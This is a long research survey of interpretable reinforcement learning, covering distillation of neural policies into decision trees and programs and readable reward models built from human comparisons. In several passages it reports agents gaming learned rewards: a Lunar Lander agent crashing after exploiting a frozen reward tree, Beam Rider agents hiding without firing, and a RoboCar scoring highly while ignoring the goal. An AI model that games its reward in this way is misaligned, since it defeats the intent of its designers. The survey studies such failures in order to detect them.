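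The number of wrong actions a policy takes can be a very poor measure of how much reward it earns. In an example from the same paper, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A side exit near the left end leads to a prize, and the right end holds a prize almost as large. The best policy walks left and takes the exit. A policy that always goes left makes only one mistake, at the exit, but earns nothing. Always going right disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere, yet it earns nearly as much as the best policy does.

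VIPER's tree for the Atari game Pong had 769 nodes and won every point, as the neural policy did. The tree's input was the position and motion of the ball and paddle, not the screen image. DAgger's tree needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, against 4,189 for the neural policy.

Few people would read a tree with 769 nodes, but a program can check it. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 test games, but an automatic checker found a case where the ball starts near the edge and the paddle wavers and misses it. The researchers fixed this by adding one test at the top of the tree, a repair that would probably be very hard to make in a neural network. The checker then proved that the corrected policy never loses.

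### Searching for a program

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, distilled neural policies into short programs, mainly for a car-racing simulator. A person first writes a *sketch*, which fixes the program's general shape but not its details. Their sketch allowed if-then rules that switch between *PID controllers*, standard engineering formulas that compute an action from the current error, its recent total and its rate of change.

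The search tries programs similar to the current one, shorter ones first, and tunes their numbers to match the neural policy's actions. Like VIPER, it then runs the new program and collects the neural policy's actions for the situations the program encounters. One resulting program for the accelerator uses only two of the car's 29 sensors. Its target engine speed, on the simulator's scale, is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise.

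The programs were slower than the network, at 62 seconds a lap against 54 on the easier track and 159 against 110 on the harder one. But they steered more smoothly, and they finished all four unfamiliar test tracks, while the network crashed on every one. Without the sketch, 12 hours of searching, the limit, produced no program that could finish a race, so the method depends on somebody knowing roughly what a good driving program looks like.

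The neural policy is less essential. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) search for factory-scheduling programs, judging them only by when the last job finishes. The programs switch between familiar rules of thumb, such as doing the shortest operation first. The search changes a program's structure at random, tunes its numbers in trial runs and keeps the best version. With only 100 training runs, it found programs that beat both the fixed rules and neural methods. One program has two conditions, each of which tests whether a weighted sum of five quantities, such as the share of machines that are free, is positive. The sums are easy to calculate, but few people could predict when they will turn positive.

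### Blurring the tests

*Soft trees* restore the missing gradient. In Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, each test sends a state down both branches at once, in proportions given by a logistic function:

$$\mu(s) = \sigma\big(\alpha(\beta \cdot s - \phi)\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is a list of weights on the state variables, $\phi$ is the threshold, and $\alpha$ sets how sharp the test is. Suppose a test sends 73 percent of a state to a leaf that pushes right with probability 0.9, and 27 percent to one that pushes right with probability 0.2. The policy then pushes right with probability $0.73 \times 0.9 + 0.27 \times 0.2 = 0.71$. This probability varies smoothly with every parameter in the tree, so an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm can train the whole tree.

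The resulting tree is hard to read because every test mixes all the variables and every leaf contributes to every action. After training, a program therefore hardens the tree. It keeps only the variable with the largest weight in each test, gives the test a yes-or-no outcome, and keeps only the most probable action in each leaf.

| Task | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
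| Cart and pole | 500 | 499.5 | 500 |
| Tracking wildfires with drones | −32.0 | −36.4 | −86.7 |
| StarCraft II skirmish | 6.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Lunar Lander | 97.9 | −88 | 87.7 |

The hardened tree was still much better than the network at tracking wildfires, but in Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, hardening ruined a good policy. Training had improved the soft tree but had done nothing to keep it close to a hard one.

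### Changing the problem

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) keeps the neural network during training but changes the task. The policy can learn about the state only by running tests before each real action, such as whether the pole's velocity is above 0.3. Each test carries a small penalty. A real action erases the results, and the testing starts again.

Since the next move depends only on the test results so far, the behaviour is always equivalent to a decision tree, even if a neural network produces it. After training, a program extracts this tree without approximation by following both possible results of every test.

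One of their experiments shows why this can be better than imitation. A car drives along a three-lane road. One lane is safe but earns 10 percent less, and the other two have potholes. With enough tests, the best policy weaves between the potholes. If the tree has to be shallow, it can't store all their positions, and it should stay in the safe lane. The new method found this solution. VIPER copied as much of the weaving as would fit and hit potholes. (Topin and colleagues designed the road to make this point, and with the cart and pole both methods got full marks.)

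SPOT optimises the tree directly, without a neural network. It needs a complete list of the possible states and the probability of every move between them.

1. Calculate what each state is worth under the current tree, and how often the tree leads there.
2. Find the tree whose next actions are best on those values, giving more weight to states that come up often.
3. Repeat with the new tree, and finally keep the best one found.

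Step 2 is an exact search. It divides the possible trees into groups, calculates for each group a score that none of its trees can exceed, and discards groups that can't beat the best tree found so far. Each round therefore ends with the best tree for that round's values. The proof that the whole procedure reaches the best policy assumes that a tree of the permitted size can express that policy, which a small tree often can't.

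*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) presents the closest competing method, which puts the tree and its long-term consequences into one large optimisation problem. With an hour per problem and at most three tests per action, SPOT found a better tree than this method on five of nine problems and a worse one on four. Starting SPOT from a tree that the competing method had found in five minutes raised one of SPOT's worst scores from about −0.01 to 0.64, but made three other results worse than the competing method's.

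In one of the problems, a tiger hunts an antelope on a 5-by-5 grid. Eight leaves cover all 625 states, and the rules make sense. For example, if the antelope is by the left wall and the tiger is far to the right, the tiger closes the horizontal gap first. The largest problem had 7,958 states, still far fewer than a robot has when its joints can take any angle.

### What counts as readable

These researchers mostly call a policy interpretable if a person can step through it by hand, a property known as *simulatability*. Following Zachary Lipton, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, distinguish how hard it is to work out one action from how hard it is to read the whole policy. For a decision tree, depth measures the work for one action, and the number of leaves measures the length of the policy. A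 tree with ten levels of tests and 1,024 leaves needs only ten comparisons for any action, but reading all of it would be slow and tedious.

Silva and colleagues asked 15 people to trace cart-and-pole policies by hand. They worked faster with a tree or a list of rules than with a neural network, and rated both more interpretable, even though the researchers had simplified the network's weights to make the arithmetic easier. After seeing the full network, the participants said they would have given up on it.

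Studies with people are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues used a computer's effort as a stand-in:

1. They distilled neural networks into about 40,000 small policies of four kinds: weighted sums, ordinary trees, trees with a weighted sum in each test, and very small networks.
2. They "unfolded" the policies into plain Python programs that write out every operation in order.
3. They measured how long each program took to choose an action, and how many bytes it occupied.

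Unfolding was necessary because, without it, small and large policies of the same kind got similar measurements. Trees ran faster than networks, which agrees with user studies that found trees easier to understand. But a network could take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters, so neither kind was more readable on both measures.

Running time and number of bytes don't measure whether the tests mean anything to the reader. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, measure readability by counting leaves and acknowledge the same weakness, because people may find a large tree with familiar variables easier to read than a small one with obscure variables.

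Their method starts with a distilled tree of up to 1,024 leaves and cuts it down. A program runs the tree, counts how often it uses each node, and removes a batch of the least-used ones. If the reward falls too far, the program puts them back and tries half the batch, because a rarely used node may be the one that prevents a crash. It also merges neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which doesn't change behaviour. The program logs every accepted edit, so a person can see how each cut affected the reward.

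In a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, the full tree earned 90 percent of the neural policy's reward. This fell to 52 percent when the tree was reduced to 116 leaves, then rose to 78 percent at 32 leaves. Scores varied widely between runs, so some of the recovery may be luck.

### Does readability cost performance?

Kohler and colleagues conclude that a more interpretable policy does not necessarily get less reward. In Lunar Lander, policies could be simplified up to a point without losing reward, and in Pong only fairly simple policies succeeded. The researchers suggest that a simple form can prevent overfitting. But in Seaquest, where the state consists of 180 numbers, none of their small policies solved the game.

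*Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL* (Polenciuc, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Delft, reports much less encouraging results. Polenciuc trained trees on recordings of three simulated robots and compared them with an ensemble of 1,000 trees. Trees with at most three levels or eight leaves averaged 8.0 on a normalised score, and those with at most five levels or 32 leaves 10.7. The ensemble averaged 76.8. Trees with no limit on leaves reached 63.6, but were far too large to audit.

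| Source | Task | Readable policy | Its score | Score of network or ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Pong | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Topin and colleagues | Cart and pole | Depth 2 | 200 | 200 (maximum) |
| Ringer and Tokic | Lunar Lander, continuous | 32 leaves | 206 | 262 |
| Ringer and Tokic | Half-cheetah | Up to 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Polenciuc | Three robots, nine data sets | Depth 5 or 32 leaves | 10.7 | 76.8 |

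Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. The cart needs one of two pushes, while half-cheetah has six motors that can each take any setting. A tree with 32 leaves and a fixed command in each can give only 32 commands, which allows only crude running. Not all readable policies have this limit, as Kohler and colleagues cite earlier work in which weighted sums controlled such robots well. For half-cheetah, that means six sums of 17 terms each. People can calculate these sums, but it's doubtful that doing so would help them understand the robot.

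Whether a tree counts as a success also depends on the measure used. On half-cheetah, VIPER's tree scored 4 percent lower than its network, and Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 44 percent lower than theirs. Ringer and Tokic's tree still had the higher score of the two, because their network was twice as good. Kohler and colleagues count half-cheetah as solved at 3,000 points, and both trees meet that standard.

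The thesis's trees also had a harder learning task, because they copied recorded actions, many of them mediocre, and had no neural policy to label new states. But the trees without a size limit learned from the same recordings, so the size limit probably explains most of the loss. The trees also took a target return as an input. Changing that target from 0.90 to 0.85 cut one large tree's score from 114 to 59, so a person could follow every test in the tree and still be surprised by what it did.

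On this evidence, readable policies often perform as well as unreadable ones in tasks with a few state variables and a few possible actions. For robots with several motors, trees small enough to audit seem to perform much worse.

In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) argue that rules for every small movement soon become unreadable in complex games. They use readable rules only to choose between skills, such as surfacing for oxygen or shooting an enemy in Seaquest, and leave each skill to a neural network. Their agents are competitive with ordinary neural ones. A reader can tell from the rules why the submarine is surfacing, but not how it will steer on the way up.

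### Where the user comes in

In all these methods, the best policy is the one that scores highest on a given reward. Someone who wants a shorter tree can limit its depth, as in SPOT, or raise the penalty for each test in the method of Topin and colleagues. They have to choose either setting before seeing a tree. Choosing the penalty also means deciding by hand how much reward one fewer test is worth, like deciding how many crumbs are as bad as one broken glass.

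The alternative is to choose after training. Pruning the Lunar Lander tree produced a series of candidates, including one with 1,024 leaves that scored 236 and one with 32 leaves that scored 206. Many people would give up 30 points for a tree they can read in a few minutes, but the pruning program has no way to learn that from them. It also can't learn that a user prefers a slightly longer tree that tests altitude and speed to a shorter one that uses less familiar quantities.

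## Reward models that people can read, from 2021

The readable policies in the last section all maximise a hand-written reward. A reward fitted to people's comparisons is usually a neural network, and nobody can check what it favours by looking at its weights. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, first posted online in late 2021, Bewley and Lecue (2022) fitted a *reward tree* instead. Each test in the tree compares one number describing the state or action, such as the distance to the goal, with a threshold, and each leaf holds a reward.

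A tree for the table-cleaning robot might give a reward of 0.9 per step if fewer than five crumbs remain, and −0.5 if the sponge is far above the table. A reader can see which situations the tree distinguishes and what reward it gives each one. However, the policy trained on this reward is still a neural network.

### From comparisons to leaves

Small adjustments can't find the right tests for a reward tree any more than for a decision-tree policy. Bewley and Lecue therefore split the fitting into simpler steps:

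1. Give every run a score, so that the differences between scores match people's answers as closely as possible.
2. Spread each score evenly over the run's time steps.
3. Set each leaf's reward to the average of the steps that fall into it.
4. Grow the tree by splitting leaves, each time choosing the split that most reduces the variation within leaves.
5. Prune the tree to the size that best balances accuracy against length.
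6. Choose new pairs to ask about, and repeat.

The first step uses Thurstone's model. If an answer gives a probability $y$ that one run is better than another, their scores should differ by $\Phi^{-1}(y)$. The program records a confident answer as 0.9, which implies a difference of 1.28, and a tie as 0.5, which implies no difference. It then finds the scores by least squares. Bewley and Lecue had tried the Bradley-Terry model first, but it gave a few runs enormous scores, and one mistaken answer could reorder the whole ranking.

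Steps 2 and 3 amount to one formula. If run $i$ has score $\mu_i$ and $T$ steps, of which $N_{xi}$ fall into leaf $x$, the leaf's reward is

$$r_x = \frac{\sum_i N_{xi}\, \mu_i / T}{\sum_i N_{xi}}.$$

Suppose two runs of ten steps have scores of 10 and 0. Each step counts as 1 in the first run and 0 in the second. The first run spends eight steps in leaf A and two in leaf B, and the second does the reverse. Leaf A then contains eight steps worth 1 and two worth 0, so its reward is 0.8. Leaf B's reward is 0.2. With these rewards, the first run scores $8 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 0.2 = 6.8$ and the second scores 3.2.

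The order is still right, but the gap has shrunk from 10 to 3.6. The two steps that the good run spent in leaf B raised B's reward, and the bad run lowered leaf A's. Rewards of 1.33 for A and −0.33 for B would reproduce the original scores exactly. Bewley and Lecue tried fitting rewards that way, but the results were brittle because a leaf could get an extreme reward from a single step of one unusually good run. Spreading each run's score evenly over its steps gives steadier rewards, and readers can trace each reward back to the runs behind it. The drawback is that things good runs do often get credit whether or not they helped.

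In the same example, all 20 steps are in one leaf with a reward of 0.5 before the split, and the squared errors add up to $20 \times 0.25 = 5$. Splitting the leaf into A and B reduces the total to 3.2. To grow the tree, the program tries every threshold on every variable, makes the split with the largest reduction, and repeats this until the tree has 100 leaves. This is the standard CART procedure, so existing software can do it quickly.

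To prune the tree, the program undoes the splits one at a time, starting with the latest, and measures how well each smaller tree predicts the answers. The predictions require a variance for each leaf, which the program calculates from the spread of the step values in that leaf. In the example, both leaves have a variance of 0.16, so the gap between the runs has a standard deviation of 3.39. The tree therefore predicts that a person will prefer the first run with probability $\Phi(3.6/3.39) = 0.86$. The program adds 0.01 to the prediction loss for each leaf and keeps the tree with the lowest total. The final tree was sometimes quite sensitive to that 0.01, but Bewley and Lecue used the same value for every task to avoid cherry-picking.

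The program also uses the variances to choose which pairs of runs to ask people to compare. It gives each run an optimistic score, equal to its score under the tree plus two standard deviations, which is 13.4 for the first run and 9.8 for the second. The program is more likely to choose pairs with a higher combined optimistic score, which favours runs with high or uncertain scores under the tree. People can then mark down runs that the tree overrates, and their comparisons among good runs train the tree to distinguish good behaviour from very good behaviour.

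### An hour of answers

Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four simulated tasks. Two were standard, Lunar Lander and swinging a pendulum upright, and the researchers built the other two. In FoodLava, a dot moves through a small maze to reach food and avoid lava, and in RoboCar, a four-wheeled car drives around obstacles to a goal. Each reward tree used 600 to 620 answers, about an hour of work at ten answers a minute.

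In the first experiment, an agent learned each task from its standard reward, and the program recorded all its attempts, from clumsy to skilled. A synthetic labeller used the same reward to compare pairs of these recordings. New agents trained on the resulting trees matched the original agent on the pendulum and RoboCar, and did slightly worse on the other two tasks. Performance was similar when the labeller judged the new agent's own runs during training. For FoodLava, one tree learned this way placed the edges of the food region at 7.95 and 8.06, when both were at 8.

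For the second experiment, 62 people answered an online survey. Each saw ten pairs of recordings per task and rated from 0 to 10 which was better and by how much. Nobody told them the standard reward. On Lunar Lander and the pendulum, agents trained on their answers did only slightly worse than those trained on synthetic answers. On FoodLava and RoboCar, training failed. The participants had also ranked the tasks by how hard they were to judge, and this ranking predicted where the method would work.

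The survey does not fully test the method, because the program updated the tree only after collecting all the answers. Until then every run had the same score, so the program chose pairs at random instead of using optimistic querying.

### Why RoboCar drove away from the goal

The RoboCar policies trained on the survey sometimes reached the goal, and sometimes ignored it and drove straight ahead. To find out why, Bewley and Lecue read the tree. Its rules were roughly these:

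- Within 1.16 units of the goal, the reward is at its highest.
- Between 1.16 and 5.84 units, there is a smaller positive reward.
- Further away, the reward is negative if the car leaves a narrow corridor along the middle of the map.
- Inside the corridor, it is positive if the car faces away from the goal and negative if it faces towards it.

The first two rules are sensible, while the others reflect causal confusion. The car always started in the corridor, facing right, and found the goal more easily when it lay straight ahead, so most successful recordings showed a car that hardly left the corridor. Successful cars also often turned away from the goal to get around an obstacle, while many unsuccessful ones drove straight towards the goal and spent the rest of the run stuck against an obstacle. Spreading each run's value evenly over its steps gave all those stuck steps a low value, which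 made facing the goal look bad.

The tree also helped explain how training went wrong. A chart of the time spent in each leaf showed that within the first 50 of the 1,000 episodes the agent had learned to avoid the penalties for leaving the corridor, which discouraged it from exploring. Its visits to the goal peaked around episode 700 and then declined. In one late episode it drove straight ahead with the goal behind it, yet its learned reward was among the top 10 percent.

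Biased recordings can't be the whole explanation, because the synthetic labeller's judgements of pairs from the same recordings had produced a tree that worked. The answers and the choice of pairs were different. A direct penalty for hitting obstacles would have solved the problem, but Bewley and Lecue suspect that the participants did not mark down collisions consistently enough for the tree to learn this penalty.

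### The danger of stopping early

In a third experiment, one of the two authors gave answers while the agent trained on FoodLava and Lunar Lander. Initially, the author gave all the answers in the first 100 episodes, and the tree stayed fixed after that. The agents then earned high learned rewards while their true performance declined, as with the frozen reward models for Atari games in 2018.

The trees again showed why the agent failed. In Lunar Lander, the agent got a high reward for being close to the ground at any speed, so it came down fast and crashed. In FoodLava, the high-reward region extended past the edge of the food, so the agent sometimes stopped just short of the food.

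The author then repeated both tasks with the same number of answers, but spread them over more of the training (300 of 400 episodes in FoodLava and 190 of 200 in Lunar Lander). The new Lunar Lander tree rewarded slow descent and penalised speeds above 0.55, and the landings became softer. Both agents now did almost as well as the ones trained on the true reward.

This fits the earlier finding that new queries stop an agent from exploiting loopholes, but it is weak evidence by itself. Each setting had only one run, and the person answering the queries had already practised once. In the second Lunar Lander run, the agent also had only ten episodes left to exploit the fixed tree.

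### Trees against neural networks

Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, compared reward trees with neural reward models on three simulated tasks for a fast jet, to see how much performance is lost by making the reward readable. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, present the same experiments to aviation engineers, so the two papers count as one set of results. The motive is that expert pilots can recognise good flying but cannot always say what makes it good. A readable model of their preferences could score a trainee's flight and show the reasons for the score.

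In Follow, the jet has to turn around and join another jet on a straight path. In Chase, it has to keep an erratic jet in sight at a set distance without flying too low. In Land, it approaches a runway. Each flight lasts 20 to 25 steps of about one second each. The reward models receive 30 features, such as distance, altitude and roll angle, which the researchers chose with the help of aerospace engineers.

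The researchers changed the method. The program now chooses the split that results in the fewest wrongly predicted answers, because low variation within leaves is only loosely related to predicting answers. It also grows a new tree after every flight, since the original version tended to get stuck with its first few splits. The agent now plans at each step instead of following a trained policy. It uses neural networks to predict the jet's motion and takes the first action of the plan with the highest learned reward.

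A synthetic labeller gave 1,000 answers about 200 flights. The table shows how much true reward the agent lost by planning with a learned reward, as a share of what it would lose by acting at random. A negative number means the learned reward worked better than the true one. Each figure is the median of ten runs.

| Task | Neural network | Tree, new splitting rule | Tree, original splitting rule |
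|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The neural network did best on all three tasks, but with the new rule, trees with only about 20 leaves came close on Chase and Land. The trees were furthest behind on Follow, where the true reward is a weighted sum, which a tree has to approximate in steps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees may catch up as the true reward becomes less linear, but caution that three tasks are too few to establish this.

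On Follow and Land, the trees predicted the labeller's answers better than the network did, but the agent flew worse with them. As in earlier studies, the model that predicts comparisons best isn't necessarily the best one for an agent to optimise.

Both the trees and the networks still performed well with only 250 answers, and their performance didn't drop much until about 20 percent of the answers were wrong. The trees tolerated poor data at least as well as the networks did, and perhaps slightly better.

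#### Reading the Chase tree

The researchers then read the best of the ten Chase trees, which had 17 leaves. They had written the true reward, so they could check the tree against it. The true reward depends on distance (ideally 20), line of sight, roll angle and altitude, with a large penalty for flying below an altitude of 50.

All four appear in the tree, and the altitude threshold is right. With this tree, the jet flew too low in only 8 of 500 test flights. The ideal distance is missing. The tree's smallest distance threshold is 43.3, so it does not distinguish a jet at 20 from one at 40 or one about to collide. The tree also tests features that the true reward ignores, such as whether the gap between the jets is growing. That may have helped, since the agent did slightly better with this tree than with the true reward.

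One leaf, for situations where the other jet is very far away, has a high reward that seems unjustified. The researchers traced it to a single second of one flight. That flight was the eighth best of the 200, and the method spread its credit evenly over time, so that second got a full share.

They could also trace a reward back to the labeller's answers. The leaf for low altitude contains 30 time steps from four flights. The labeller compared these flights 49 times with flights that passed through the neighbouring leaf, and preferred the other flight every time. For a single flight, the program can print the rules that applied at each moment. One printout shows the reward rising for 16 seconds as the jet closes in on its target, then falling sharply as it drops below 50.

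A flying instructor could probably use a printout like that. But no pilot took part in the study, to give preferences or to read the results. Real pilots would also disagree with each other, and their reward might depend on something outside the 30 features.

### Trees for images

The reward trees above need a short list of meaningful numbers, and a test on one pixel of a camera image would tell a reader nothing. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, used soft trees, the kind that Silva and colleagues had used for policies. Each test combines all the pixels and sends an image partly down each branch. If $P_\ell(s)$ is the share of state $s$ that arrives at leaf $\ell$, and $v_\ell$ is the leaf's value, the reward is

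$$r(s) = \sum_\ell P_\ell(s)\, v_\ell .$$

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss can train the whole tree at once. The trained tree can then give either a *soft* reward, which is the sum of all the leaf values weighted by each leaf's share of the state, or a *hard* reward, which is the value of the leaf with the largest share. If 73 percent of a state arrives at a leaf worth 1 and the rest at a leaf worth 0, the soft reward is 0.73 and the hard reward is 1. Only the hard reward lets a reader follow a single path from the image to the reward.

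Kalra and Brown first tried the cart-and-pole task, using only the cart's position and the pole's angle as inputs. A synthetic labeller rewarded every step in which the pole leaned less than 12 degrees and the cart stayed on the track. The runs it compared came from random actions, so the pole nearly always fell long before the cart could reach the end of the track.

The tree had three tests, and plots showed that they depended mostly on the pole's angle. None marked the ends of the track. Policies trained on this reward still balanced the pole almost perfectly, because a cart that starts in the middle seldom gets near the edge. Kalra and Brown call this *silent misalignment*, where the reward is wrong but the behaviour looks right. When they started the cart at the edge of the track, the policies lasted about 8 steps out of 200, compared with 172 for one trained on the true reward. A neural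 reward model had the same fault, but finding it required training a policy and testing it from an unusual start.

The next tasks were grids in which each square showed a picture of a handwritten digit, and the digit was the reward for standing there. The last tasks were two Atari games. The table gives the share of the best possible return for the grids, and the average score over the middle half of ten training runs for the games, using the better of two versions of the tree.

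| Task | Soft tree | Hard tree | Neural reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with digits 0 to 3 | 98.1% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Grid with digits 0 to 9 | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| Breakout | 29.3 | 16.6 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 94.9 | 64.1 | 254.9 |

The trees did well on the grids. With four digits, the tree again had only three tests, and maps of the pixels that influenced each test were fairly easy to understand. One test separated 1s from 2s by the vertical stroke in the middle. With ten digits, the tree was four levels deep, and Kalra and Brown found it hard to work out how the tree sorted the digits.

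On the Atari games, the soft trees scored well below the neural reward model, and the hard trees, which are easier to read, scored lower still. One soft tree averaged more than the network in Breakout, 83.5 to 58.3, but only because of a few very good runs. Kalra and Brown suspect that hard rewards are too sparse to learn from. A soft reward rises gradually as the agent approaches something good, while a hard reward stays the same until the state crosses into another leaf.

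The researchers interpreted the Atari trees by sorting game images by how strongly each test sent them left, then looking at the images at both extremes. In Breakout, the tree rewarded images with many missing bricks rather than the moment when the ball hits a brick. This is another silent misalignment, because hitting bricks also leaves fewer of them.

In Beam Rider, images of a shot about to hit an enemy ship got a reward of 1, but images with the yellow flash of a destroyed ship got 0. The screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, which probably caused this error. Agents trained on this tree moved to one side of the screen and never fired. Agents trained on the neural reward model did the same, and that model's fault became apparent only after they had learned to hide.

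### Readable features for language models

Even a tree with only 20 leaves needs meaningful features to test, but a language model represents a text answer as thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that translates these numbers into a list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any one text, and then approximately reconstructs the original numbers from the list. Because it can use only a few features at a time, each one tends to correspond to something people recognise, such as emojis or a refusal to answer.

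Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, applied this to the comparisons themselves, before anyone fits a reward model to them:

1. A language model converts each of the two answers into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program subtracts one list from the other.
2. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the difference with 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
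3. GPT-5 looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model applies the description to new pairs, and the program discards descriptions that don't match the feature.
4. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

The method uncovered a serious fault in data from LMArena, a website where the public votes between chatbots' answers. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning answer often contained unsafe content. Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 votes in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. It scored 46.2 percent on a safety test, compared with 8.9 percent for a reward model trained on the original votes and 25 percent for guessing. Its other abilities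 hardly changed.

The features predicted preferences better than guessing, but on average over seven data sets their improvement was only 67 percent of an ordinary reward model's. A correct description can also mislead. In one data set, answers that stressed environmental sustainability lost far more often than others, although three-quarters of the people judging them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability had nothing to do with what the users had asked. A reward model trained on these votes might still penalize answers that stress sustainability when it is relevant.

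#### Inside the reward model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put the autoencoder inside the reward model. Their model, SARM, keeps the lower half of a language model and discards the rest. The autoencoder translates the numbers at the last token of an answer into features $z_i$, and the reward is a weighted sum,

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i .$$

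The program uses the usual Bradley-Terry loss to fit the weights and adjust the lower half of the language model on about 80,000 comparisons. GPT-4o then reads texts that activate each feature and describes the feature. For example, a feature for harmful advice has a negative weight, and one for calculations and programming has a positive weight.

Developers can also adjust the weights. Zhang and colleagues found the feature most closely associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight. The scores of good answers to safety-related prompts rose, while other scores barely changed. Readability didn't seem to reduce accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the largest version scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for the best conventional model of similar size in the paper's table. Two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2. These experiments tested the reward model rather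 than a chatbot trained on it.

SARM is much harder to read than a tree with 17 leaves. Its largest version has 65,536 features, and up to 192 of them can contribute to a single score. Some of the feature descriptions also look doubtful. The texts that activate a feature labelled as ethical considerations include a routine invitation to ask more questions, and those that activate one labelled as derogatory and offensive include a mild joke about tourists in a bar.

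Developers have some reason to trust such labels. In *SAFER*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) had people and GPT-4o rate 100 features of a reward model for their relevance to safety, and the two gave identical ratings for more than 80. But judging whether a feature relates to safety is easier than describing exactly what activates it. *SparseRM* (2025) also scores answers from autoencoder features, and only four of its ten most prominent features for a test of truthfulness were directly about whether statements are correct.

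#### Naming the concepts first

With a *concept bottleneck*, developers name the features in advance instead of afterwards. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses ten concepts, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, honesty and safety. One network estimates an answer's score on each concept, another uses the prompt to set each concept's weight, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. Suppose that for one prompt correctness has a weight of 0.6 and readability 0.1. If one answer scores 1 higher than another on correctness, 2 lower on readability and the same on everything else, its reward is 0.4 higher, and the model gives it a 60 percent chance of being preferred.

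The model needs labels for the concepts as well as for overall preference, which means up to ten extra questions per pair. Laguna and colleagues therefore have the program select the questions it predicts will be most informative, each about one concept in one pair. The model learned the concepts faster with these questions than with random ones, while its accuracy on overall preferences stayed about the same.

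GPT-4o answered all the concept questions, so the study doesn't show that the ten scores match what people mean by those words. The list of concepts can also hide a fault. For example, it omits flattery, so if people reward flattery, the model can capture that only through another concept, perhaps helpfulness. A reader would then see a high helpfulness score and have no reason to suspect a problem.

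### What reading has achieved

In several of these studies, researchers found a real fault by reading the reward model. The best examples are Beam Rider and the cart and pole, where the fault was visible before any policy had trained on the reward. With RoboCar, Bewley and Lecue already knew that something was wrong, and they identified the fault by reading the tree.

Nearly all the people who read the reward models had also built them, and they often knew what to look for. Kalra and Brown knew that their recordings rarely showed the cart leaving the track, and the aircraft researchers could compare their tree with the true reward. The closest thing to an outside check is a small study by Movva and colleagues, who asked three other machine-learning researchers to rate 47 features but did not require them to find a fault. The three rated all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful.

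None of these studies compared how many faults separate groups of people found in readable and ordinary reward models, and none showed that reading a reward model led to a better policy. Movva and colleagues came closest to showing this. They found a fault, corrected the data and got a safer reward model, but did not train a chatbot with it. Kalra and Brown left repairing faulty trees to future work.

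Reading the reward may be useful even when the policy is also readable. Kalra and Brown point out that a policy shows which action an agent takes in a situation but not what the action is for, and that it depends on the agent's body and surroundings. A reward could carry over to a different robot.

People who can read a reward still can't tell from it what the agent will do. The agents here used neural networks to choose actions or predict their results, and a network can fail to learn what its reward favours. The RoboCar tree gave its highest reward for reaching the goal, so someone who read only that part of the tree would have expected the car to go there.

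## Training interpretable policies on human comparisons

All the readable policies described so far came from a given reward. Such a policy could instead be trained in the usual way on a reward fitted to human comparisons of behaviour clips. But clips can't show everything that matters to someone who has to read the policy.

The earlier decision tree for the cart and pole has two leaves and pushes the cart the way the pole is swinging. A longer tree could start with the same test and then check the other three state variables on each side, giving it 16 leaves. If all eight leaves on one side push right and all eight on the other push left, the two trees choose the same action in every state.

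The probability that a policy $\pi$ produces a trajectory $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau \mid \pi) = P(s_0) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

In a trajectory's probability, only $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ depends on the policy, and it is the same for both trees. They therefore produce the same trajectories equally often, so any score calculated from trajectories, such as a summed reward or a regret, has the same average for both. A person who sees only clips cannot tell which tree produced them, so no number of comparisons will teach a reward model to prefer the shorter tree.

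A program could settle this case without human judgment. Ringer and Tokic's pruning method already merges neighbouring leaves that give the same action. Human judgment matters more when the shorter tree earns slightly less reward, or when two trees of equal length test different variables.

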